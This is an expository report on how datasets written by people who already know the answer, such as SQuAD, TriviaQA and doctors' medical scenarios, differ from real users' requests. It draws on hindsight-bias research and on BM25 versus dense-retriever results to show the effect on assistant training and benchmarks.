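# Ecological validity of alignment datasets whose instruction writers already know the answer

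## What makes a dataset resemble real use

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on large collections of example requests and test them on others. Ecological validity is the degree to which findings from a study or dataset hold in the naturally occurring situation they are meant to represent. For an assistant, that situation is usually a person typing a request for something they do not have, very often an answer. But people who already knew the answer wrote many of the example requests, and programs generated others by working backward from an answer. This difference can affect both what an assistant learns and what its test scores mean.

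In a randomised trial of chatbots as health advisers, doctors wrote detailed scenarios with symptoms, lifestyle details and medical history, and participants had to find out from a chatbot what to do. One scenario, according to the University of Oxford (2026), described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes two participants who started from the same symptoms: a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", added the other symptoms and asked what to do. OpenAI's GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room. The other wrote "I have a terrible headache and my neck is stiff", mentioned the sensitivity to light, and didn't ask a question. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache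 and recommended a dark, quiet room. The underlying condition was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* notes that the second recommendation might kill a patient.

A doctor who writes such a case starts from the diagnosis and knows that a sudden onset matters, so the description includes it. A frightened person at home knows only that they are in pain and may not think to mention how quickly it began. The researchers do not know why the model gave opposite advice, and the messages differed in more than the word "suddenly". The participants also had no headache themselves and were working from a doctor's description. OpenAI has since retired the model they used.

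### Where requests enter training and testing

To build an assistant, developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next word or part of a word (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The resulting model can continue a text, but it does not reliably help someone who asks it for something, so developers then train it further on requests.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a method that became standard. The team began with an instruction dataset of about 13,000 requests paired with good responses, which came from about 40 contractors. The assistant learned to imitate those responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then produced several responses to each of 33,000 requests, and the contractors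 ranked them. The team used the resulting preference dataset to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a response by how much the contractors would probably like it. Finally, the assistant responded to 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise its scores.

Developers usually add a penalty in that final step to keep the assistant close to its starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In simplified form, training then tries to maximise

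average over requests x in D of [ r(x, y) − β · KL ]

where D is the collection of requests, y is the assistant's response to x, r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the assistant has drifted, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The average runs over D and nothing else. If D held only headaches as doctors describe them, with every relevant fact already present, the assistant would gain nothing by asking when the pain began.

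Variants of this recipe have since appeared. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model, though each pair still belongs to a request. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another variant, in which a program assigns the reward, for instance by running a unit test on code or checking for an exact match with a stored answer. An exact-match check needs the answer before training starts, so every such request comes with a solution, whoever wrote it. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and program-checked rewards, one after another.

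One source of requests can supply more than one stage of training. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, supplied 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples in *Olmo 3*'s supervised fine-tuning data and 30,248 of its some 150,000 preference pairs. Companies that publish much less detail also depend on prompts and preference data, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions both for reinforcement learning. Commercial teams repeat this training cycle and revise the requests as they go, so they have to choose whose requests to use many times.

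Resemblance to real use also matters in testing, because developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. On the same requests, they tested versions of GPT-3 that they had trained on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language-processing tasks with instructions attached. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, compared with 30% for the FLAN model and 27% for the T0 model. This suggests that public datasets were a poor stand-in for customers' requests. It is weaker evidence about the effect of who wrote the requests, since InstructGPT had also gone through preference training. The customers also mostly wanted text written for them and less often needed classification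 or question answering, and this difference in tasks could account for much of the gap.

### Ecological, external and construct validity

A finding has external validity if it holds outside the study that produced it, for other people, tasks or settings. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) treats ecological validity as a special case of this, where the other setting is one that occurs naturally. If a chatbot diagnoses the doctors' headache case correctly, and does equally well on cases about other diseases by doctors in another country, the result has some external validity, but it doesn't show how well the chatbot would respond to one anxious line from a patient.

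Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon behind it. *Towards Ecologically Valid LLM Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ecological validity, which it bases on whether an evaluation represents how people use models in practice.

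In practice, ecological and construct validity overlap. The doctors' case may be a good measure of diagnostic knowledge, but it is a poor measure of "giving the public sound medical advice", because drawing out missing facts is part of giving advice and the full description leaves none to draw out. Construct validity therefore depends on the claim being made, and Bean and colleagues count ecological validity among the features that affect construct validity. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part.

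Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it in a much narrower sense than is common now, to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing an observer wants to infer from it. In an example from *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, someone guesses a stranger's age, and the ecological validity of a visible cue is its correlation with the stranger's actual age. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how later writers conflated this with Brunswik's separate idea of representative design, which is much closer to the subject of this report. *Keep it real* recounts that Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled their subjects to generalise to a population but did not sample their stimuli and tasks in the same way.

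Holleman and colleagues would rather drop the modern usage of "ecological validity." They object that it has no agreed definition and that critics use it to dismiss experiments without saying what standard the experiments fail. They want researchers to specify the context they are interested in. This seems right, and researchers can do so while still using the term. For example, a researcher can check whether a dataset is unlike the messages of people who do not know what is wrong with them, but the complaint that it is unlike "the real world" is too vague to check.

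*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) separates the input content, the task the model performs, and the context of the exchange, which helps identify the part of a test that is at fault. A writer who knows the answer affects mainly the content. Many mismatches have other causes. For example, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks favour science and fact lookup, while users want broader knowledge that they can apply. That mismatch could persist even if every benchmark question came from someone who sincerely wanted to know the answer.

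### An ideal procedure and five departures from it

De Vries and colleagues were writing about language user interfaces, which are programs that people operate in ordinary language, such as Siri or a system for querying a company database. They proposed an ideal procedure for research on them:

1. Identify a group of people who would benefit from using language to do a particular task, compared with the tools they have.
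2. Record conversations in which a simulated system helps with that task.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and assess how satisfied they are.

Researchers need examples of how people talk to a system in order to train it, but they can't collect those examples before the system exists. The simulation in the second step avoids this problem by having a human operator, the "wizard" in a Wizard-of-Oz study, play the machine and turn each request into a database query or some other action. Ideally the users believe they are talking to a machine, since people adjust their language to the listener.

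Collecting data this way is expensive. Most of the older collections that researchers made with such care contain tens to hundreds of utterances, far too few for modern training methods. Later projects saved money by departing from the ideal, and De Vries and colleagues describe five common departures.

| Departure | Example | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic language | BabyAI, where a small grammar generates commands for a toy world | The range of human phrasing |
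| Artificial task | GuessWhat, a game of finding a hidden object in a picture by yes-no questions | A use that anyone has for the system |
| Not working with prospective users | VQA, SQuAD and Spider, with questions about images, Wikipedia articles and databases | The people who would want the answers |
| Scripts and priming | MultiWOZ, where a script tells the "customer" what to book | The user's own aims and words |
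| Single-turn interfaces | Natural Questions, from Google searches | Follow-up questions and corrections |

De Vries and colleagues classify the use of question writers who don't need the information as "not working with prospective users". Computer science students, for instance, wrote the Spider questions without wanting to learn anything from the databases. De Vries and colleagues argue that this can make a trained model much less useful to its intended users than its scores suggest.

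Writers who already know the answer appear again, less obviously, under "scripts and priming". MultiWOZ participants did not know which restaurant the system would find, but written instructions told them what to want, and often how to say it. One participant, told to look for Chinese food in the south, asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues suspect that a person with no script would just say "Chinese restaurant". The headache trial departs from the ideal in the same way, since its participants worked from a written scenario. It is not obvious which way this skews the results, because the script supplies facts that a patient might never notice, but a patient has far more reason to be thorough.

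A realistic task does not guarantee realistic questions. Bean and colleagues list writing a correct database query from a plain-language question as an example of a complete real-world task, yet de Vries and colleagues fault Spider, a dataset for that same task. Analysts do need such queries, but they might not have phrased the questions as Spider's student writers did, or thought of them at all.

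A realistic asker does not guarantee a realistic exchange. The questions in Natural Questions came from people who wanted to know something, but each person could ask only once. In one small set of database conversations that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36% of the questions depended on earlier parts of the conversation. They advise starting with a small, realistic test set, which is affordable, unlike a large realistic training set. Researchers could then keep training on cheaper data and at least find out whether the model works for real users.

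### Information-seeking and probing questions

In *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering datasets, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) regard the question writer's purpose as the most fundamental distinction among them. Someone who asks an information-seeking question wants an answer they do not have, whereas someone who writes a probing question knows the answer and wants to test a person or a machine. Information-seeking questions tend to come from users of search engines and forums, and probing questions from exam writers and paid crowd workers. Most probing questions are about a particular passage or image, and these are clearly artificial, because a person who had the passage and wanted a fact from it would simply look.

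Probing datasets are still useful because their makers can target rare or difficult kinds of reasoning. This is hard to do with search logs, since people don't ask a search engine complex questions that they expect it to fail on. Real questions are also hard to score. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of Natural Questions is ambiguous, and a benchmark is unreliable when its questions have several defensible answers. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can recognise a brain haemorrhage from complete information should use the doctors' description. But a high score on that description doesn't show that the model can safely advise whoever types in a symptom.

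Claims about how well information-seeking data represent real use can also go too far. Rogers and colleagues warn against treating any one source as the "natural distribution" of questions, since Google searches do not represent everything a person asks in a day. A search log is good evidence of how people search, but weaker evidence of what they tell a chatbot.

The wording of a question does not always show where it came from. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" could easily come from a prospective student, but it is from SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions about Wikipedia articles. Annotators for a later dataset, TopiOCQA, were given questions from Natural Questions as starting points for new conversations. The wording stayed the same, but nobody in those conversations needed the answer any more. Classifying a dataset properly therefore depends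 on knowing what its writers knew when they wrote.

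## What it means for the writer to know the answer

A writer knows the answer if, when they settle the wording of a request, they already have what the response is supposed to supply, such as a fact, a diagnosis or a piece of working code. Such a person or model is an answer-aware writer. The definition applies to one request at a time, so a cardiologist is answer-aware when writing a quiz about heart rhythms but not when asking a chatbot how to contest a parking fine.

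### Five grades of knowledge

| Grade | What the writer has while writing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere seeker | A need of their own and no answer | Someone whose Google search became part of Natural Questions |
| Scripted seeker | A need that someone else assigned and no answer | A MultiWOZ participant with instructions to look for Chinese food |
| Answer-aware writer without evidence | The answer, from memory or notes | The author of a quiz question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia from the web |
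| Evidence-exposed writer | The passage, image, database or code that contains the answer | A SQuAD annotator with a Wikipedia paragraph on screen |
| Writer who starts from the answer | A finished response that needs a matching request | A program that performs instruction backtranslation, generating an instruction that an existing text would satisfy |

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, sorted five datasets by whether the question writers knew the answer and whether they had seen the evidence for it. The people who wrote the questions in Natural Questions didn't know the answer and hadn't seen the evidence. TriviaQA's writers knew the answer, and SQuAD's writers also had the evidence. In the paper's examples, a Google user asked "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" A TriviaQA writer asked what L. Frank Baum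 called his home in Hollywood, and mentioned that Baum wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. A SQuAD writer asked which other automobile club "chose to simplify the divide", which means little to anyone who can't see the paragraph.

Sincere questions also introduce a bias, because somebody has to find the answers afterwards, usually with an automatic search tool, and this favours whatever answers the tool returns. Lee and colleagues present all these biases as properties of the datasets rather than as criticisms, since they doubt that anyone could collect unbiased data at a practical cost.

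Some writers fall between the grades. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduces QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers. Twenty-five people who study or work in language processing were paid to write the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. Other people then read the papers and answered. The writers could search for papers that interested them, and 94% of the abstracts were new to them. They were much closer to sincerely seeking answers than someone following a MultiWOZ script, but they were still paid to ask, and they were instructed to ask only what they expected the paper to answer.

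A script can also pass on its author's knowledge. The participants in the headache trial were scripted seekers, but one who copied "suddenly" from the scenario was repeating a detail a doctor had chosen. It therefore makes sense to grade the script and the message separately.

Sometimes the writer doesn't know the answer, but someone who does decides which requests to keep. When Lee and colleagues adapted Natural Questions for their experiments, they kept only questions that had an answer of five tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer. The remaining questions have their original wording, but every one has a brief, known answer, which is not true of everything people type into Google. Reviewers filtered the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in a similar way, and they could see the tests for a correct fix. If reviewers also edit the requests, their knowledge can affect the wording and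 details too.

### Similar conditions with different causes

Question writers can be experts in a subject without knowing the answers to their questions. About 70% of QASPER's question writers had some experience in the field, but they did not know what the papers contained. SQuAD's annotators had the answer in front of them, even when the subject was new to them. Experts may ask unusual questions, but replacing them with novices doesn't help if the novices can see the answer.

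Whether a machine wrote the questions is also separate from whether the writer knew the answers. If a language model reads only the abstract of a paper that appeared after its training ended, it can write questions about the rest without having seen the answers. If the model reads the whole paper first, it is an evidence-exposed writer, just as a person would be.

People who sincerely want answers can still be demographically unrepresentative. If a company's dataset held only the questions that students at one university asked its chatbot, the company could fix this by collecting questions from other people. That would not work for SQuAD, because even a representative sample of the public would know the answers if they wrote their questions from Wikipedia paragraphs.

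Test-set contamination happens when a model encounters test questions, often with their answers, during training. It can inflate a model's score even when the questions are sincere Google queries. A question that an annotator has just written from a new article cannot have leaked into training data yet, but the annotator could see the evidence while writing it.

### Hard cases

An author may ask an assistant to cut the second sentence of a paragraph and move the date to the front. The author can already picture the result and only wants someone else to make the edits. This author is answer-aware by the definition above, but is also an ordinary user. More often, an author asks for something like "make this less stiff" and would recognise a good version but couldn't write it. This author is a sincere seeker, because the response supplies wording they lack.

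Real users are sometimes answer-aware too, as when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia just to test it. A realistic dataset should therefore include some such requests, in proportion to how often real users make them. The problem arises when a dataset's writers know much more than the users they are meant to represent.

Someone searching for an article they have read before may remember whole phrases from it and use them in their query. They are still sincerely looking for the article, because they don't have it. A close match between a question and its source therefore doesn't prove that the writer could see the source when writing the question.

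A programmer reports that a program exports dates in the wrong order. They know what it should do and could recognise a successful fix by running the program, but they don't know which code to change. Since the response is supposed to supply that change, this programmer is also a sincere seeker. If they fix the bug before writing the report, they become answer-aware and may well point to the faulty function in the report.

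### How people ask about what they do not know

Librarians dealt with this difficulty long before chatbots. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, observed that a person at a reference desk has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". Taylor distinguished four levels through which a question develops, illustrated here with the headache:

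1. **The visceral need** is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. Something feels wrong.
2. **The conscious need** is an ambiguous, rambling description in the person's mind. This is not like my usual headaches, but I slept badly, and I don't want to make a fuss.
3. **The formalized need** is a rational statement of the question. Could a headache with a stiff neck be serious?
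4. **The compromised need** is the question as the person presents it to a library or other system, adapted to what they think it can deliver. Headache stiff neck causes.

Taylor interviewed specialist librarians for the paper, but the four levels came from earlier work. Taylor also noted that no quantitative data on the process existed. The levels are a useful way to describe asking, but they are not an experimental finding.

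A good librarian works backward from the compromised need, at least to the formalized need and sometimes to the conscious one. In one interview, a librarian recalled someone who wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before discovering that the person meant a wrapped type. A writer who already knows the answer could make the same opening request, but would have no unexpressed need for the librarian to uncover. Data from such writers may therefore be especially poor for teaching an assistant when to ask a follow-up question.

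Sincere questions can sound specific. Taylor found that people who do not know the librarian well tend to begin in positive, well-defined terms, and may even name a particular book or report. People also adapt their questions to the system. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) attributes this compromise to users' belief that the system will not process their need unless they code it appropriately. People may well make different compromises for a search engine than for a chatbot that accepts a rambling paragraph, which is another reason to be careful with search logs.

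Nicholas Belkin's 1980 idea of an anomalous state of knowledge helps explain why asking is so hard. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) write in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that an information need arises when someone recognises an anomaly in what they know about a topic, and that the person generally cannot specify what would resolve it.

Belkin and colleagues used this idea to criticise search systems that look for the text most similar to a query. Such systems assume that users can specify what they need, and that their query will resemble a document that meets the need. But a query usually describes something the user does not know, while a document states what its author knows. Both assumptions hold for an evidence-exposed writer, who can specify the missing information because they are looking at it, and whose question resembles the document because they wrote it from the document.

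Belkin and colleagues analysed the problems of 35 people and judged similarity search intuitively appropriate for only two. The sample was small, and they based this judgement on how people described their problems rather than on a count of failed searches. They also accepted that users can sometimes specify exactly what they need, for example when looking for a familiar article.

### Why knowledge is hard to set aside

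Experiments on judgement suggest that telling answer-aware writers to imagine they don't know the answer would not work very well.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff studied how learning an outcome changes people's view of what led to it. He gave students descriptions, each about 150 words long, of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students saw only the description. Others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

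Fischhoff found that telling students an outcome had occurred raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to predict the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. This task is the closest of the three to that of a writer who knows the answer, and knowing the outcome still shifted the students' predictions by 8.7 points.

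The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the description said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." On a seven-point scale, students without an outcome rated its relevance at 4.28, those who believed the British had won at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won at 4.11. Students in the third experiment expected people who did not know the outcome to find the same facts relevant. A doctor who knows that the headache is a brain haemorrhage may similarly find it obvious that a patient would mention the sudden onset. Fischhoff compares this thinking to solving a maze backward, which hides the places where someone entering from the front could get lost.

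The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one success. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people tried to answer as if they did not know. After one of the failures, from 2025, the researchers concluded that Fischhoff's original experiment has low replicability. The direction of the bias seems a safer basis for argument than the 8.7 points.

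Perhaps people would do better if they had a reason to try. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested this with money. They first asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports written before the results were known. Other students then read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. A simple model describes their guesses:

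guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the first group's average prediction

If w is 0, people ignore what they know, as they should, and if w is 1, they assume everybody else knows it too. For example, if the first group predicted $3 per share, the company earned $4, and an informed student guessed that the group had predicted $3.50, w would be 0.5.

Students earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the correct figure, but their guesses were still biased toward the actual earnings. Telling them the correct figure after each guess made no measurable difference. In another version, students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, which roughly halved the bias. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders were slightly more active, which may have helped to correct the others. Dataset writers usually work alone, so nothing comparable would correct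 them. Paying them more or showing them examples of their mistakes might help less than hoped.

Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford demonstrates the effect of already knowing the answer. Newton asked one group of people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and another group to name the songs from the tapping alone. According to an account in Defense Industry Daily, the tappers, who could hear the tunes in their heads, expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners named only 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

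Newton's experiment points to a different error from Fischhoff's. A writer who knows the answer doesn't always make a request easier to answer. The writer may include a revealing detail because it seems obviously relevant, but may also leave out something essential because it seems too obvious to mention. The SQuAD question about the automobile club has both faults, since it repeats the paragraph's phrasing but never explains what "the divide" is.

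Participants in these experiments estimated how likely events were or predicted other people's answers. None of them wrote requests, so applying the results to datasets is an inference, though a reasonable one. Some effects in this field have also been smaller when retested. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments on a related effect, in which people more often wrongly attribute their own knowledge to someone else when the resulting answer seems plausible. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but less than half as large.

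### What one detail is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a revealing detail contributes. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that a symptom has four equally likely causes. Each has a probability of 0.25, and the uncertainty is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the same as the result of two coin tosses.

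Now suppose that the request includes a detail that makes one cause 85% likely and leaves 5% for each of the others. The uncertainty becomes

0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.85 bits

The detail has removed about 1.15 of the 2 bits of uncertainty, so the person who wrote the request has done more than half of the diagnostic work. These figures are invented, but they show how much one word such as "suddenly" could matter.

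An assistant that has to ask for the detail is worse off because it doesn't know what the reply will be. The figures above would arise, for instance, if 85% of patients with the first cause had a sudden onset, compared with 5% of patients with each of the others. A quarter of all patients would then answer "yes" to a question about sudden onset, and a "no" would leave about 1.79 bits of uncertainty. On average, the question would remove only about 0.44 bits. A doctor who starts from the diagnosis can pick the detail that removes 1.15 bits every time, while an assistant may need to think of and ask several questions to remove as much uncertainty.

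### Four channels of distortion

A writer who already knows the answer can distort a dataset through the choice of what to ask, the wording of the requests, the details they contain, and the fact that every request has an answer.

Knowing the answer is most likely to distort a question's wording when the writer has the evidence in view. Lee and colleagues describe an "artificially large" overlap between the words of SQuAD's questions and the words of the passages that answer them. A patient might write that it hurts to put their chin on their chest, while someone reading the medical notes would write "neck stiffness". When a question repeats the wording of the notes, a model can find the right passage by matching words, without working out that the two descriptions mean the same thing.

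Writers who know the answer can add unnecessary detail even without the evidence in front of them. The TriviaQA question names Baum and also mentions his most famous book, though either would identify him. Lee and colleagues attribute such hints to the lack of an information need behind the question. In a medical or coding request, the extra detail may be what a competent assistant should have asked about.

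A writer who starts from an answer will almost always produce a question that can be answered. In QASPER, where the writers did not start from answers, about 10% of the questions had no answer in the paper, even though the writers had tried, as instructed, to ask only questions that the paper would answer. People without that instruction might well ask more unanswerable questions. Filtering can also ensure that every question has an answer, even when the askers were sincere, as it did when Lee and colleagues kept only the Google questions with short answers. A model trained only on answerable requests gets no examples in which the right response is that there is no answer.

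Bias in which questions get asked is the hardest distortion to detect, because each question can look natural on its own. SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions come from only 536 documents, and its writers could ask only what those documents answered. Rewording a question or removing a hint will not recover the questions that nobody thought to write. For example, a person with the worst headache of their life may want to know how many painkillers they can take before work, but a doctor who starts from the diagnosis has little reason to write that question.

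## Evidence from question-answering benchmarks

Question answering provides some of the clearest evidence of how a writer's knowledge affects a dataset, because researchers have run the same systems on questions from people who knew the answers and from people who did not. In 2019, Lee and colleagues used the five datasets they had sorted by what the question writers knew to test an old search method that matches words and a new one that learns to match meanings. The new method did better on questions whose writers had not known the answers, while word matching did better on the rest.

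### How the five datasets got their questions

Natural Questions comes from Google searches, while WebQuestions comes from Google Suggest, which offers completions as someone types. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) notes that WebQuestions questions all begin with a word such as "what" or "who". Their answers are entries in Freebase, a database of facts. CuratedTrec draws on a question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference that used real queries from sources such as the MSNSearch and AskJeeves search logs.

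The people who asked the questions in WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, like the Google users behind Natural Questions, did not know the answers and had not seen the evidence. Annotators later used automatic tools to help find the answers for all three datasets. TriviaQA and SQuAD did not need this step because their question writers started with the answers.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, describe showing crowd workers a Wikipedia paragraph and giving them about four minutes to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. To discourage copying, the workers were reminded to avoid the paragraph's words and phrases, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions and found that every one differed from its answer sentence in wording or grammar, so the workers were not simply copying. But one worker asked "Who went to Wittenberg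 to hear Luther speak?" about a sentence in which students "thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", changing "thronged" to "went" and leaving most of the sentence intact.

### Matching words and matching meanings

A system that answers questions from a large collection of text usually has a retriever, which selects a few passages, and a reader, which extracts an answer from them. Lee and colleagues compared retrievers, using the same kind of reader throughout.

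The older retriever, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) sets out the score as a sum over the question's words:

score = Σ log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here N is the number of passages in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word appears in the passage. L is the passage's length, and A is the average passage length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score is reduced for long passages.

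Suppose a collection has a million passages and "Wittenberg" appears in 100 of them. The first factor is then about 9.2. For a common word such as "to", which might appear in 900,000 passages, it is about 0.1. With typical settings (k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4) and a passage of average length, the second factor is 0.53 for a word that appears once. A single match on "Wittenberg" adds about 4.8 points, while a single match on "to" adds less than 0.1.

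BM25 does not count synonyms as matches. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it calls Sauron "the villain", so BM25 misses the most important match, between "bad guy" and "villain".

A learned retriever can make that connection. It works as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage into a list of numbers. Lee and colleagues used 128 numbers for each of more than 13 million passages.
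2. A second encoder turns the question into a list of the same length.
3. The system multiplies each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. A higher total means a better match.
4. The reader receives the passages with the highest totals.

Training adjusts the encoders so that a question scores higher with the right passage than with wrong ones. The scores s become a probability:

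probability of the right passage = e^s(right) / Σ e^s

The sum includes the right passage and the wrong ones. If the right passage and a single wrong one both score 2, the probability is 0.5. If training raises the right passage's score to 4 and the wrong one stays at 2, the probability rises to 0.88. The calculation does not require the question and passage to share any words.

Lee and colleagues first trained their retriever on ordinary text by removing a sentence from a passage and having the retriever find the passage it came from. For example, it had to match a sentence saying that "they" were slower than horses but had great stamina to a passage about zebras. In 10% of cases, the researchers left the sentence in the passage so that the retriever would also learn that shared words are useful. When they always removed the sentence, accuracy on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points.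 When they never removed it, accuracy fell by 6 points, and the results were nearly identical to BM25's. Leaving in the whole sentence is an extreme case, but the result suggests that a retriever may learn little more than word matching if its training questions share too much wording with the passages.

### The reversal

The table gives the percentage of test questions for which each system's answer exactly matched a reference answer, apart from minor differences such as capitalization.

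| Dataset | What the writer had | BM25 | Learned retriever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Neither answer nor evidence | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | Neither answer nor evidence | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | Neither answer nor evidence | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | The answer and the evidence | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

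These scores compare two systems from 2019 and don't show how well current systems answer questions. The comparison still matters because a developer who tested only on SQuAD would have chosen BM25, while one who tested only on Google queries would have chosen the learned retriever.

Two examples help explain the difference. One Google user asked "how many senators per state in the us". BM25 favoured a passage about Georgia's constitution, which mentions senators, and the system answered 56. The learned retriever found a passage about the US Senate, and the system answered two. Another user asked what the New Orleans Saints' symbol is called. The passage with the answer calls it a "logo", but BM25 led the system to a passage saying that the team had become "a symbol for that community".

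BM25 did better than the learned retriever when a question contained an exact and unusual name. For a question about when "diary of a wimpy kid double down" came out, BM25 found the passage about that book, while the learned retriever led to an answer with the date of another book in the series. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to the difficulty of fitting very specific concepts into 128 numbers.

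Writers who know the answer tend to include distinctive names in their questions. The TriviaQA question about L. Frank Baum's home adds a book title, which gives BM25 several distinctive terms to match. The SQuAD question about automobile clubs names the Automobile Club of Southern California, although the question is about a different club. By contrast, "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" has few useful search terms besides "zip" and "code", which appear in many passages that never explain the name.

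### Other explanations for the reversal

The five datasets differ in ways other than what their question writers knew. For example, SQuAD's questions come from only 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them may learn to favour those articles instead of learning to search.

Most of BM25's 13-point lead on SQuAD's test questions may come from the dataset's narrow range of articles. Lee and colleagues also reported scores on development questions, which researchers use to check a system while building it. They took SQuAD's development questions at random from the training data, so many probably concerned the same articles as the training questions, while the test questions concerned different ones. On the development questions, BM25 led the learned retriever by only 1.6 points (28.1 to 26.5). Even so, the learned retriever failed to beat BM25 there, although it led by 6.5 to 17.7 points on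 the development questions of the three datasets with sincere questions.

The result also depends on how good the learned retriever is. In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues built a stronger one that represented each passage with 768 numbers and was trained directly on pairs of questions and passages. They measured top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer. On TriviaQA, their retriever scored 79.4%, compared with 66.9% for BM25. BM25 still did better on SQuAD, with 68.8% to the retriever's 63.2%, even when the retriever was trained on SQuAD.

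This seems to suggest that seeing the evidence matters and merely knowing the answer doesn't. However, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* that the original comparison had underrated BM25. They reproduced the learned retriever's scores almost exactly, but their version of BM25 scored higher than the original version on every dataset.

| Dataset | BM25, original study | BM25, replication | Learned retriever, replication |
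|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTrec | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 |

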